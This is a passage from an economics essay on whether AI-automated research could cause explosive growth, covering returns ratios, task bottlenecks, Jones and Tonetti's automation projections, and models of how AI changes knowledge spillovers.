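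Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to do the work of 1,000 more. If only capability improves, research input can never exceed the work of 2,000 people, because the same chips must cover more and more tasks. Efficiency gains have the same effect as a growing number of AI researchers. Without those gains, progress slows, as it does with any fixed research staff.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit total research. When AI can do half of the tasks, even unlimited machine research raises the total to no more than the work of about 5,900 people. When AI can do 90 per cent, the limit is the work of about 366,000 people.

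Efficiency and capability each have their own returns ratio. For efficiency, this is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. For capability, it is the number of times the limit set by human tasks doubles. Growth explodes only if both ratios are above 1, and the lower one determines the long-run path. If the lower ratio is below 1, the growth rate falls towards zero, but technology still has no ceiling.

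The efficiency estimate is based mainly on the fall in the computing power that models need to reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Combined with three other sources, this gives a 2.5-fold gain a year. Research staff grew about 2.4-fold a year, so the ratio is 1.07. For capability, the paper uses METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI can complete half of the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would take. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. The ratio is 3.45 after removing the part due to more computing power and converting task length into a share of research work.

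The second ratio depends on the assumption that each doubling of task length automates about 60 per cent of the research work that people still do, however long or unusual the remaining tasks are. This is a bold extrapolation, because the paper estimates the percentage from 96 test tasks, which may not resemble the hardest parts of research.

In 49 per cent of simulations that vary all of the inputs within plausible ranges, both ratios are above 1. This does not mean that an explosion has a 49 per cent chance, because the ranges are partly a matter of judgement and the model omits the computing power that experiments need. The efficiency ratio is the lower of the two in 80 per cent of simulations. It is also the harder one to estimate, because figures for the yearly efficiency gain range from 9 per cent to more than threefold. The lowest figure counts only improvements that work equally well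 for small and large models, and using it would give an efficiency ratio of about 0.1.

Close to the threshold, it also matters less which side the ratio is on. By the calculation used in the table for chess, vision and language models, a ratio of 1.07 would make efficiency infinite after 17 years. With a ratio of 0.99, growth would slow, but its rate would take more than a century to halve, and software would run into some other limit long before then.

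### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues use data on current AI systems to estimate the strength of the whole loop. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' results on many tests into a single scale. Tripling the efficiency of AI algorithms adds about 7 points. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been growing about threefold a year, so to keep the loop going, those 7 points must triple research effort, or raise it by roughly 15 per cent for each point.

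The observed gain seems to be smaller. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, the best score among Anthropic's models rose by 16 points. Over about the same period, AI went from having no clear effect on engineers' productivity to quadrupling it, according to a survey of Anthropic's staff. Cunningham and colleagues think the survey figure is probably too high, but even if it is right, productivity rose by only 9 per cent per point. A threefold improvement in algorithms would then raise research effort 1.9-fold instead of threefold. By this estimate, the feedback is a little over half as strong as it would need to be.

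The 9 per cent figure is an average, however, and the effect of each point seems to be rising. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4, the average would still be 9 per cent, but the recent gain would be 19 per cent per point, above the required 15 per cent. The required gain could also be higher than 15 per cent. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing faster than threefold a year and efficiency is not, each unit of research is achieving less than the calculation assumes.

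Passing the threshold might produce only a temporary "growth spurt". Suppose training a model has two stages which each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only the second. Reducing the computing power that stage needs to a tenth would cut the total by 45 per cent, and reducing it to zero would cut the total by only half. Other improvements have a natural ceiling. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

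Capability could even have a ceiling while algorithms keep improving. Many of the most valuable methods found so far help only models trained with a great deal of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

capability = min(A, T) · T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. If T stays at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but any further improvement in A does nothing until the company gets more chips. Researchers may, however, have found methods that suit large models because companies were building large models. With a fixed number of chips, they might look for other kinds.

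The economic loop could supply those chips. AI companies already use revenue and outside investment to buy more of them, which improves their models and attracts more money. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that better software alone could sustain an acceleration in AI progress at about 50 per cent. It gives about 65 per cent for better chip designs and about 80 per cent for producing more chips. These estimates are judgements, but their order is plausible. Building factories takes longer than rewriting software, but the extra chips can be used for both experiments and training.

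### From AI to the rest of the economy

Even an explosion in AI might not spread to other fields. Suppose that AI software keeps improving 2.5-fold a year, and that general technology has a returns ratio of 1/3. If machines do 5 per cent of general research, this improvement eventually adds about 1.5 percentage points a year to the growth of general knowledge. If they do half, knowledge grows by about 17 per cent a year even with a constant number of human researchers. A fast field can therefore keep a slow one growing at a steady rate, but only while the fast field keeps improving.

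If software explodes too quickly, other fields may not have time to benefit much. With the language-model ratio of 1.89, software becomes infinitely efficient in 2.3 years. Suppose that general knowledge starts out growing by 2 per cent a year, with λ = 1 and β = 3. If machines do 5 per cent of general research throughout, knowledge grows by only 4.9 per cent over those 2.3 years, compared with 4.4 per cent if AI doesn't improve. Most of the increase in machine research comes in the last few weeks, too late to add much knowledge. If machines do half of the research, general knowledge becomes infinite on the same date as software efficiency. Real software would hit some limit first, but the share of other research that machines can do clearly matters as much as the speed of progress in AI.

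That share could stay low because AI might improve mainly at improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. AI systems can practise finding faster algorithms millions of times because the results are easy to check, while progress in biology or management may need data that nobody can produce that quickly. The feedback loop needs only the narrow capabilities, so AI research could accelerate while economic output did not. But better algorithms might also improve the broad capabilities, by letting AI systems learn from much less data in areas where it is scarce.

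So far, progress in AI has had little visible effect on output. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms in the past three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. Neither figure looks like the start of explosive growth, but executives have no special knowledge of what future AI systems will be able to do.

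Fast progress in some goods may also add little to total output if they are gross complements to the rest. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) compares the economy to a chain with weak links and argues that growth accelerates only once AI has automated the vast majority of them. If AI made half of all goods 100 times more plentiful and ε between the two halves was ½, total output would not quite double, and after that it could grow only about as fast as the scarce half.

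## An economy where some research tasks cannot be automated

Research has weak links too. Charles Jones notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. The computer can invert a matrix, a common step in statistics, almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. If AI does most research tasks and people have to do the rest, the pace of discovery may come to depend on the people.

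### The most that unlimited machines can add

Suppose that research consists of many equally important tasks, and that r is the amount of work that goes into each. If ε is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, research input is

R = [average of r^((ε−1)/ε)]^(ε/(ε−1))

At ε = 0.5, this is the harmonic mean of the work on each task. A project whose stages have to come one after another behaves in the same way. Suppose a project has ten stages, each with its own team of ten people, and each stage takes a month. If AI finishes nine stages instantly, the project takes one month instead of ten. The other 90 people can retrain and join the remaining stage. If ten times as many people finish it in a tenth of the time, research becomes 100 times as fast as it was originally. Better AI cannot speed it up further, because the other nine stages already take no time.

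In general, if machines do a share s of the tasks and ε is below 1, unlimited machine input raises research input by a factor of

(1/(1−s))^(1/(1−ε))

compared with the same people doing every task. If the people whose tasks disappear don't move to the remaining ones, the outer exponent is only ε/(1−ε).

| Share of tasks that machines do | Limit at ε = 0.3 | Limit at ε = 0.5 | Limit at ε = 0.5 if nobody moves |
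|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7 times | 4 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 27 times | 100 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 720 times | 10,000 times | 100 times |

The limits of 5,900 and 366,000 people for an AI company with 1,000 researchers come from the same formula, with ε = 0.61.

Most of the gain comes early, as it does when an economy adds capital to a fixed workforce. If ε = 0.5 and machines can do half of the tasks, research input reaches 91 per cent of its limit when machines do ten times as much work as people.

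### Growth after the limit

When machines did all the research, growth slowed with a damping coefficient of β − λ, because research input kept rising with knowledge. If some tasks need people, extra machines eventually add almost nothing to research input. It then stays constant, and the damping coefficient returns to β, as with a fixed human workforce.

The next table assumes that λ = 1, β = 3 and ε = 0.5, and that growth is 2 per cent before automation. It also assumes that so many machines arrive at once that research input immediately reaches its limit.

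| Share of tasks that machines do | Growth rate at first | Years until growth is back to 2% | Knowledge after 100 years | Growth rate by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | – | 1.9 times the start | 0.29% |
| 50% | 8% | 12.5 | 2.9 times | 0.32% |
| 90% | 200% | 16.5 | 8.4 times | 0.33% |

The initial rate in the last row is not realistic, since firms would take years to adopt the machines. But the growth rates after a century are nearly the same in all three rows. Because 1/g rises by β every year, with β = 3 growth after 100 years cannot be above 1/300, or 0.33 per cent, however fast it was at first. Automation does permanently raise the level of knowledge, in the long run to 1.6 times what it would otherwise have been if machines do half of the tasks, and to 4.6 times if they do 90 per cent.

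### If the human share keeps shrinking

The list of tasks that need people may get shorter over time. If these tasks' share of research shrinks by 2 per cent a year and ε = 0.5, research input can grow by about 4 per cent a year with the same number of people, because halving the share quadruples the limit on research input. With a returns ratio (λ/β) of 1/3, knowledge then grows by about 1.3 per cent a year without slowing down. At ε = 0.3, research input grows by 2.9 per cent a year and knowledge by just under 1 per cent.

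This also requires machine input to grow by 4 per cent a year. If it grew only in proportion to knowledge, at 1.3 per cent, machines would eventually become the scarce input, and growth would slow as it does when machines do everything. That could take more than a century if machines were very plentiful at the start.

Growth also slows if the human share stops shrinking. If the share falls by 2 per cent a year, it takes about 150 years to go from 100 per cent to 5 per cent. If nobody can automate the last 5 per cent, the damping coefficient is β from then on. Steady automation can therefore delay the slowdown for several generations but not prevent it.

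### What a research budget buys

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies a task model to a single laboratory or field. The laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines to make progress as fast as possible. He shows that the effect of AI depends on the share of tasks it can do, how productive it is at them and how strongly the tasks complement each other.

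At ε = 0.5 his result reduces to a short formula. Let C be the number of times more work that a dollar buys from a machine than from a person, on the tasks that machines can do. Compared with a laboratory that employs only people, progress is faster by a factor of

1 / (s/√C + 1 − s)²

| Cost advantage of machines (C) | Machines can do 50% of tasks | Machines can do 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.3 times as fast | 6.8 times |
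| 100 times | 3.3 times | 28 times |
| 10,000 times | 3.9 times | 84 times |
| Unlimited | 4 times | 100 times |

The limits are the same as before, because the laboratory uses the money it saves when machines get cheaper to pay people for the remaining tasks. When AI can do half of the tasks at a hundredth of the cost, making the AI another hundred times cheaper speeds up research by less than a fifth. Extending the AI to 90 per cent of the tasks instead, still at a hundredth of the cost, makes research more than eight times as fast.

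Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has asked about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much more research a somewhat smarter AI would produce. In Benjamin Jones's model, making AI 1 per cent more productive speeds up research, in the short run, by 1 per cent multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on machines. If machines can do half of the tasks, research speeds up by 0.5 per cent when machines cost the same as people, but by only 0.09 per cent when they are 100 times cheaper. The theory can be tested because laboratories know what they spend on machines. If that share of the budget fell as AI improved, it would suggest that the other tasks were holding research back.

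The human tasks differ greatly between fields. An economist who wants to use confidential American data has to get approval from the Census Bureau, work at a secure data centre and have the results cleared for release. Designing a cancer drug requires laboratory measurements of proteins, then tests in cells, animals and people. AI might write the economist's code in minutes, but it would not speed up the approval.

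### Laboratories, equipment and waiting

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, likewise predicts uneven progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology the most, because researchers there can rely on reasoning and simulation. Particle physics and drug development would speed up less because their experiments are slow or expensive. They still think AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

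How far cognitive labour alone can raise research input depends on how easily it can replace equipment. Their weight of 0.7 for cognitive labour, applied at every scale, implies an elasticity of substitution (ε) of 1 between cognitive labour and physical inputs. With laboratories and equipment fixed, 100 times as much cognitive labour then raises research input 25-fold, and further increases can raise it without limit. If ε is 0.5 and the two inputs start with the same weights, 100 times as much cognitive labour raises research input only 3.3-fold, and no amount can raise it much further.

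To fit a century of 2 per cent growth into a decade, knowledge would have to grow by 20 per cent a year. If λ = 1 and β = 3, research input would have to reach about 4,000 times today's level by the end of the decade, partly because ideas would have become harder to find. If the elasticity ε is 1 and laboratories stay as they are today, cognitive labour would have to increase about 140,000-fold, or 3.3-fold a year. Such an increase is conceivable, given how fast computing power and AI software have been improving. If ε = 0.5, growing knowledge this fast is impossible unless laboratories also expand more than a thousandfold.

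Unlike the number of people, the amount of equipment can grow because an economy can build more of it. If laboratories grow in proportion to output and machines do everything else in research, research input also eventually rises with knowledge. The damping coefficient is then β − λ, as with full automation. A shortage of laboratories can therefore delay a burst of growth for years, but it does not slow long-run growth as much as a fixed number of people does.

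Someone also has to handle the samples and repair the instruments. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can do three quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings. Each year over the past 50 years, robots have become able to do about 2 per cent of the physical work that they could not yet do. But they are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3 per cent of job tasks, and if prices fall as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 per cent. These figures cover all jobs, not just laboratory work, but they suggest that many experiments will need people to do the physical work for a long time.

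More equipment doesn't shorten the wait for some experimental results. A trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however many clinics take part. Researchers can run more trials at once, but until they find an early sign in the blood that predicts the final result, each round of discovery takes at least as long as its slowest experiment.

### How fast machines took over tasks in the past

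A 2 per cent annual fall in the share of tasks done by people is close to what has happened in the economy as a whole. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply a task model with ε = 0.3 to American production. Their March 2026 draft estimates that machines did 33 per cent of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. The share done by people therefore fell by an average of 1.7 per cent a year.

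The formula for the limit implies that concentrating people on fewer tasks at that rate raises labour-augmenting productivity by 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4 per cent a year. The measured rise was 2.3 per cent. Automation therefore accounts for all of the rise, and everything else, including people getting better at their tasks, contributes about −0.1 per cent a year. The calculation assumes that machines took over tasks that had used at least as much labour as the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti think this is reasonable, because work that is hard for people, such as long calculations, is often easy for machines.

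Replacing a person with a machine does not raise productivity much at first, because a firm makes the switch when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine improves. Machines' productivity at their tasks rose at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. If machines had improved just as fast but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened.

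These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates of automation. Jones and Tonetti asked it to list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how far each was automated in each decade. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, people and other sources contributed up to 1.1 per cent a year, nearly all of the 1.2 per cent growth in total factor productivity. The advantage of machines could then be as small as 0.1 percentage points. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results.

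The evidence that tasks are complements is stronger. Computers became much more powerful and cheaper after 2000, but the share of business income that goes to their owners fell from 4.3 to 3 per cent. If computers could easily have replaced other inputs, firms would have bought enough of them to raise that share. Most estimates of ε between capital and labour are also below 1. But all this evidence comes from the production of goods and services, and nobody has measured ε for research tasks with comparable data.

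The exact value of ε matters even more for losses than for gains. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, reports an example from Jones and Tonetti in which some tasks account for 1 per cent of GDP. Making those tasks ten times more productive raises output by less than 1 per cent, while making them ten times less productive cuts it by 68 per cent. An ε of 0.2 gives that loss, while 0.3 would give a loss of 39 per cent and 0.5 only 8 per cent. For this reason, Charles Jones worries that weak links may make the dangers of AI arrive sooner and its benefits later, since someone who uses AI to damage a single link, such as the financial system, could do great harm.

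### Projections with automated goods and ideas

Jones and Tonetti also built a model of the future in which automation speeds up both production and research. Society spends a constant share of its output on research, so research has the same weak links as the rest of the economy. New ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, and higher output pays for more research. Following Bloom and colleagues, Jones and Tonetti set λ to 1 and φ to −2, so β is 3.

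In the first version, machines keep improving as fast as they have in American business since 1950. Growth starts at 2 per cent and reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than it would be with constant growth. In the second version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 per cent, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040.

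Long-run growth depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If people always have to do 3 per cent of tasks, growth eventually falls to a low rate that depends on how fast people improve at them. If machines can do every task, growth explodes, and in the second version this happens before 2060. In the first version, the two paths look the same for the next 75 years, so until then we could not tell from growth data which one we were on.

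Jones and Tonetti also consider a path between the two, on which the human share approaches zero but never gets there. A 1 per cent rise in ideas then pays for enough research to add another 0.95 per cent in the first version and 2.06 per cent in the second. Growth therefore explodes in the second. In the first, it settles in the long run at

0.95 × n / (1 − 0.95)

where n is population growth. That is 19 per cent a year if population grows by 1 per cent, but zero if population is constant. Even then the slowdown would be extremely gradual, with a damping coefficient of about 0.05, so growth would take some 950 years to fall from 2 to 1 per cent. A value of 0.95 is also so close to 1 that the data cannot really show which side of the threshold the economy is on.

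The projections in Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future AI* have changed considerably between drafts. In January, they projected a 19 per cent gain in income by 2060 and growth of at least 5 per cent within 75 years. The fastest scenario later became faster, and Bayesian Investor cites growth of 13 per cent by 2040 in a July critique, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The National Bureau of Economic Research released the paper as a working paper in November.

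Other forecasters disagree, some expecting faster growth and others slower. Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner than the model allows, and therefore expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) considers growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and calls 4 to 5 per cent a more reasonable baseline. Charles Jones expects an outcome between business as usual and a rapid acceleration, and thinks growth could exceed 5 per cent if AI eventually removes nearly all of the weak links. Jones now has a stake in the subject. According to a note in *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of his essay, Anthropic approached him after he had finished the essay, and he went on leave from Stanford University to work for the company from 30 June.

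### Whether research would turn to the bottlenecks

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects to the January draft's assumption that new ideas improve machines at every task in fixed proportions. He argues that companies would have intense incentives to work on the tasks that hold everything else back. The March draft also assumes fixed proportions.

The incentive for companies to replace expensive labour could become much stronger, so automation could speed up even if its measured rate already includes the past effect of that incentive. In Benjamin Jones's model, when machines can do half of the research tasks at the same cost as people, the other half takes 50 per cent of the budget. When machines are 100 times cheaper, the other half takes 91 per cent, so a company that automated those tasks would have a much larger market. If this doubled the rate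 at which the human share of tasks shrinks, from 2 to 4 per cent a year, research input could grow by 8 per cent a year at ε = 0.5. With a returns ratio of 1/3, knowledge would then grow by 2.7 per cent a year instead of 1.3.

The objection is therefore serious, but it does not show that every bottleneck will be removed. A large reward can fund better laboratory robots, but it may not shorten a five-year trial or persuade a regulator to accept a machine's judgement.

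Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model as a third input, alongside capital and human labour. This would make less difference than it appears to, because an AI system that can do a task by itself already counts as capital in that task. Digital workers would remove a weak link only if they could do tasks that other machines cannot.

Coey's point about people and AI working together seems more important. Jones and Tonetti assume that either a person or a machine does each task, and that people get only about 0.5 per cent better at their tasks each year. If AI helped people to do the remaining research tasks 3 per cent better every year, research input could grow by 3 per cent a year even if the human share never shrank. With a returns ratio of 1/3, that would keep knowledge growing by 1 per cent a year. He also doubts that φ would stay the same, because AI may make it easier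 for scientists to find earlier work and combine it in new ways.

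## Economies where AI changes how far one idea helps the next

If Coey is right that AI helps scientists find and combine earlier work, AI will change the spillover parameter φ as well as the amount of research. Economists who have modelled this disagree about whether AI would make existing knowledge more useful to researchers or less useful.

AI raises φ only if it helps researchers more and more as knowledge accumulates. Suppose instead that AI doubles the number of ideas each researcher finds, whether A is 100 or 10,000. This doubles the constant c in the idea production function and causes a burst of growth, but growth then slows with the same damping coefficient as before.

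Even a large change in φ has a moderate effect at first. In the economy with automated research, where λ = 1 and φ = −2, knowledge rose to 2.2 times its starting level in a century. In that time, knowledge would triple if AI raised φ to −1 and rise to 1.9 times if AI lowered φ to −3.

### New ideas as combinations of old ones

The case for better spillovers starts from *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998), which models new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties. Thomas Edison's electric lighting network, for example, combined the light bulb with the way gas companies supplied homes. A hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs and 200 make 19,900, so doubling the number of ideas roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Weitzman concluded that people's ability to turn so many potential ideas into usable ones ultimately limits growth. AI might raise that limit.

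Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, built this into the idea production function. In their model, a researcher can use A^φ of the A ideas that exist, with φ between 0 and 1. If φ = 0.5, a researcher can use 10 ideas out of 100, or 100 out of 10,000. Researchers can therefore use more ideas as knowledge grows, but a smaller share of the total. Ten ideas can form 1,024 combinations, counting single ideas and the empty set, and 100 ideas can form about 10^30.

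Few combinations are useful. If a researcher has Z combinations to choose from, the number of new ideas is proportional to

(Z^q − 1) / q

where q measures how well researchers can search. As q approaches zero, this becomes the logarithm of Z, which is proportional to A^φ. The model then reduces to the usual idea production function, and φ measures how well researchers can get at existing knowledge.

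AI tools that find relevant papers raise φ, while those that predict which combinations will work, such as which molecules might make good drugs, raise q. If λ is 1 and the number of researchers grows by 1 per cent a year, increasing φ from 0.5 to 0.6 raises long-run growth from 2 to 2.5 per cent. The table shows the effect of q with a constant number of researchers and φ = 0.5.

| Knowledge stock | Ideas one researcher can use | Growth rate if q = 0 | Growth rate if q = 0.1 |
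|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 2% | 2.9% |
| 400 | 20 | 1% | 2.2% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.2% | 30% |

If q stays above zero, however slightly, growth eventually accelerates without limit. Agrawal and colleagues rule this out by assuming that q falls to zero as knowledge grows, because the number of combinations eventually becomes too large for any search technology to handle. Under this assumption, better search raises growth only temporarily. They admit that the assumption is appealing partly because it avoids an ever-rising growth rate, which would be incompatible with any reasonable growth model. They have no measurements of how q changes, so we cannot tell from the model whether better search would raise growth temporarily or make it accelerate without limit.

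The model also leaves out negative spillovers, because the number of ideas a person can use never falls as more are discovered. It therefore fits the returns ratio of 1/3 from American data only if λ is below 1/3. For example, λ and φ could both be 1/4. AI would then have to raise φ to 3/4 before fully automated research could sustain exponential growth.

*AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl, 2026) presents a more recent framework, developed with the same co-authors, that splits research productivity into four factors: choosing questions, generating ideas, designing solutions and testing them. Oettl thinks AI currently helps most with design. In drug research, it can screen billions of candidate molecules, but clinical trials still take more than ten years. His formula does not capture this bottleneck. It multiplies the four factors, so a thousandfold improvement in design alone would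 make research a thousand times as productive. It also sets φ to 1, as Romer did, so AI changes only c.

### Knowledge that AI filters out

Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, give a reason why AI might make spillovers worse. They assume that AI condenses existing knowledge and that only people can turn the condensed version into new ideas. People do best with an intermediate amount of material, because they need enough to combine but can only take in so much. Better AI produces a shorter digest, which helps overloaded researchers but may omit something that would have been useful later. For example, engineers designed a pattern of grooves for space shuttle runways that later made highways safer. An AI tool that specialised in road building might have left it out.

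Mi and colleagues find an "AI trap", in which faster progress in AI makes each researcher less productive. It occurs when the amount of condensed knowledge is somewhat below the ideal, because the loss of useful material then outweighs the relief from overload. Faster progress makes researchers more productive when condensed knowledge is much scarcer than this, or above the ideal.

Faster AI progress raises long-run growth even in the trap. In the long run the amount of condensed knowledge is constant, so knowledge has to grow as fast as AI gets better at condensing it. If knowledge is proportional to productivity and AI improves by 2 per cent a year, productivity also grows by 2 per cent a year. Society reaches this rate by changing the number of researchers. With one set of illustrative parameters, speeding up AI progress from 2 to 2.5 per cent a year makes each researcher 14 per cent less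 productive, and the share of the workforce in research has to rise from 40 to 58 per cent.

The American economy seems unlikely to be in the trap. The trap requires φ to be above 1, which means that, for a given level of AI, more knowledge would let each researcher raise productivity by a larger percentage. In the United States, that percentage fell 41-fold as knowledge grew. In this model, American researchers had more material than they could handle, and faster AI progress would make them more productive. They could be in the trap now only if AI had already discarded a great deal of material.

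An economy with a fixed number of researchers would not stay in the trap either. A small fall in condensed knowledge would slow research, so AI would shrink that knowledge faster than researchers added to it, and a small rise would have the opposite effect. Mi and colleagues present only theory and do not estimate how much useful knowledge AI discards.

### Research aimed at what AI can use

Joshua Gans studies how AI affects which projects scientists choose. He assumes that AI can fill gaps between known results but cannot go beyond them. If doctors know what a drug does at doses of 10 and 50 milligrams, AI can predict its effect at 30 milligrams but not at 100. In *A Quest for AI Knowledge* (2025), scientists are rewarded for discoveries that help AI users make decisions.

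AI's effect on which projects scientists choose depends on how wide a gap it can fill between old results and a new one. If it can fill only narrow gaps, scientists ignore it. If it can fill somewhat wider ones, they choose less novel projects than they otherwise would, so that the gap is narrow enough for AI to fill. They choose more novel projects only if AI can fill very wide gaps. Gans regards even the less novel projects as a gain in efficiency, because they lead to better decisions.

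He extends the argument to economic growth in *Growth in AI Knowledge* (2025), which has two different abstracts online. In both, Gans writes that AI with a limited range encourages incremental research and AI with a broad range encourages exploration, but the abstracts differ on which is better for growth. In the one on IDEAS, an index of economics papers, he writes that incremental research may make the economy more efficient in the short term but slows the advance of new ideas, while exploration speeds up long-run growth. In the one on the National Bureau of Economic Research's website, he writes that incremental research raises growth when ideas are getting harder to find, and that exploration slows it.

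The disagreement seems to be about what makes later research easier. Filling gaps helps if researchers find new ideas most easily where known results lie close together, while exploring helps if distant discoveries open up new fields. The abstracts contain no measurement that would decide between the two.

### The distance between combined ideas

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models how firms decide whether to try combining distant ideas, as when doctors adopted algorithms that scientists had used to sharpen the Hubble Space Telescope's blurred images from 1990. These combinations are less likely to succeed than combinations of similar ideas, but they are worth more and make later discoveries easier. AI makes them more likely to succeed, but it also helps a firm's rivals, so each successful invention stays profitable for a shorter time and firms have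 less reason to take risks.

How far firms reach also depends on how much of the research they automate. If machines do a share s of the tasks, the power of AI to connect distant ideas is proportional to

s^κ · (1 − s)^(1−κ)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1. This is highest when s equals κ. In the simplest version of the model, the distance that firms choose is proportional to it. If κ is 0.6, firms attempt the most distant combinations when machines do 60 per cent of the tasks. At 90 per cent, the distance is 27 per cent below its peak, and at 99 per cent it is 69 per cent below. With full automation it is zero, and Bazzichi and colleagues conclude that knowledge would stop growing.

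That conclusion follows from the formula, which gives AI no power when people do none of the work, however good the AI is. Bazzichi and colleagues justify the formula with two concerns. AI may draw researchers towards well-explored, data-rich fields, and firms that use similar AI tools may pursue the same ideas. Both could make research less original, but neither implies that all originality would disappear. They also cite as evidence a materials science study by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, which is unreliable because the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said in 2025 that it had no confidence in the data.

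Growth can keep rising with automation after distance starts to fall, because automation also makes each attempt cheaper. Suppose that κ is 0.6, that machines do the same work as people for a tenth of the cost, and that the value of a successful combination rises with the square root of its distance. The equations of the simplest version then imply that a fixed research budget produces the most progress when machines do about 97 per cent of the tasks. As automation rises from 60 to 97 per cent, firms combine ideas that are closer together, but they make so many more attempts that knowledge grows faster. The level of automation at which growth starts to fall therefore depends on the cost of AI as well as on κ, whose value here is assumed, not estimated.

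In the full model, which includes competition, cheaper AI can slow growth. In a simulation where the price of AI falls over time, more firms enter, and the extra competition leads them to attempt less distant combinations. Knowledge then grows more slowly than it would if the price of AI rose in line with knowledge. Stronger patents could offset this by letting inventors profit for longer.

### What researchers have measured

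Existing studies measure how AI changes scientists' work, but not how it changes φ. Oettl cites an analysis of 41 million natural science papers by Hao and colleagues. Scientists who use AI publish three times as many papers and receive 4.8 times as many citations, but the range of topics studied is 4.6 per cent narrower and other scientists engage 22 per cent less with the results. An earlier study, *Deep Learning in Science* (2020), found that research using deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, combines fewer ideas from different fields. Its citation counts also vary more, which is consistent with riskier research.

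Other evidence points the opposite way. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) cites a study of more than 32 million papers published up to 2019, which found that papers that made more use of AI tended to be more novel and disruptive. Those papers mostly used AI as a research method, and the effect may differ when scientists use a chatbot to summarise the literature and write the paper.

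These are all correlations, and scientists who choose to use AI may differ from those who do not. Even if AI caused the 22 per cent fall in engagement, the fall might be a one-off loss, which would lower c and leave φ unchanged.

Economists could measure φ by comparing progress per researcher in fields that use AI heavily and fields that don't, as knowledge grows in both. If AI raises φ, as it does in Agrawal and colleagues' model when AI improves access to knowledge, the AI-heavy fields' advantage should keep growing. A constant advantage would mean that only c had changed. If Mi and colleagues are right, faster AI progress should make researchers less productive in fields with a moderate amount of usable knowledge and more productive in all other fields.

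Data on the novelty of research could distinguish the other two theories. Gans predicts that as AI becomes able to fill wider gaps, projects first become less novel and then more novel. Bazzichi and colleagues predict that as firms automate more of their research, they first combine more distant ideas and then closer ones. Bazzichi and colleagues suggest measuring this distance by patent citations or by the similarity of scientific texts.

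A change in φ would take a long time to detect in the economy as a whole. If knowledge grows by 2 per cent a year, it rises by only 22 per cent in a decade, so even raising φ by 1 would increase the yearly flow of new ideas by only 22 per cent by then. The effect would show up much sooner in a field like computer chips, where the number of transistors grew by about 35 per cent a year. At that rate, knowledge grows 20-fold in a decade, and raising φ by 1 would also increase the yearly flow of new ideas 20-fold.

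## An economy where production is automated as well

AI could end the slowdown without changing φ. When machines do only the research, people still produce the output that pays for those machines, so a shortage of people limits how many the economy can build. If machines also did much of the production, the economy could build more research machines with the same number of people.

### How large a role capital has to play

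Suppose that the workforce is fixed and that capital contributes to both output and research:

Y = A · K^α

g = c · A^(−β) · K^ξ

Here g is the growth rate of knowledge. A 1 per cent rise in capital raises output by α per cent and the yearly flow of new ideas by ξ per cent. A is total factor productivity in this model, so the β of about 3 from American data can be used without conversion. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is exactly 1, so Aghion and colleagues interpret α as the share of production tasks done by machines and ξ as the share of research tasks done by machines.

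If society saves a constant share of its output, capital roughly keeps pace with output:

K ∝ A · K^α, and so K ∝ A^(1/(1−α))

With α = 1/3, a 1 per cent rise in knowledge eventually raises capital and output by 1.5 per cent. With α = 0.9, it raises them by 10 per cent, because the extra output pays for machines that in turn produce much more output. Putting this into the equation for knowledge gives

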